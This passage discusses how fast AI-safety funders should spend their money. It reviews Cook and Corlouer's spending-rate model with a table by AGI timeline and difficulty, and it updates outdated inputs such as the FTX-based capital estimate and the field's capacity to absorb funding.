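A higher exponent ε means spending faster when waiting loses a lot of value, and more slowly when interest more than makes up for the delay. A low ε keeps the spending rate between these extremes. For a funder who thinks ε is between 0.2 and 0.5, the loss from delay matters more than the exponent.

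These rates apply when capacity stays the same. If it grows, each year's budget should grow in proportion, which favours holding back some money at first.

Rising competition is a reason to spend sooner, and so is the chance that AGI arrives before the funder has spent the money. Influence also decays. At Cook's rate, influence bought in 2026 falls to 29% of its original level after five years and 3% by 2040. Funders who knew that AGI would arrive in 2040 should therefore wait until the late 2030s to buy most of their influence. But funders don't know the date, and little of the influence they buy now would last until a late arrival. Cook and Corlouer find that fast decay can justify spending heavily right away, as a bet on early AGI, if research is a poor substitute for influence.

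In 2022 they recommended that funders spend at least 5% of their capital a year on research and influence together, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. The table gives their approximate averages for 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
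| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The dates are medians. The ranges in the bottom row reflect different figures in different parts of their essay.

Cook later ran simulations with uncertainty about almost every input. The best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Funders in these simulations could spend some of their money after a warning that AGI is close, and Cook expects that the best rates would be higher without that option. He warns that he used few samples.

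The recommended rate rises with the returns exponents, though the problem with the unit of money may explain part of the increase. Cook and Corlouer also say that different exponents could easily change the split between research and influence.

Choosing the wrong spending rate may not matter much. With medium difficulty and a median date of 2040, the best schedule found is only 15% better than spending 4% a year forever, but with a median of 2030, it is 39% better.

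Several inputs are now out of date:

- The central timeline followed the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median date for AGI in October 2022 was 2040. Forecasters have since moved to earlier dates. The 2030 column describes funders with about eight years left, so in 2026 it suits someone who expects AGI around 2034.
- The starting capital of $4bn relied on a total that included $17bn belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed a few weeks after the essay appeared. Without him, the same method gives about $2bn.
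- The assumed growth in capital of 20% a year also relied on his fortune. Without it, growth from 2015 to 2022 was about 6% a year.

The Anthropic pledges, by contrast, raise the starting capital. The illustrative $39bn is almost ten times what Cook and Corlouer assumed, and they found that funders with ten times the money should spend at a much higher rate. They say their model handles the sudden arrival of rich donors poorly, though they doubt that this would change their advice much.

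Earlier AGI and more capital are both reasons to spend at a higher annual rate than the 4% to 6% from the simulations. But 5% of $39bn is about $2bn a year, and 35% would be almost $14bn. If the field's capacity grew by 40% a year from the 2026 estimate of $290m, it would be almost six years before the field could absorb $2bn a year without a fall in marginal return. A funder who expects AGI before then should spend more anyway and accept a lower return on each dollar.
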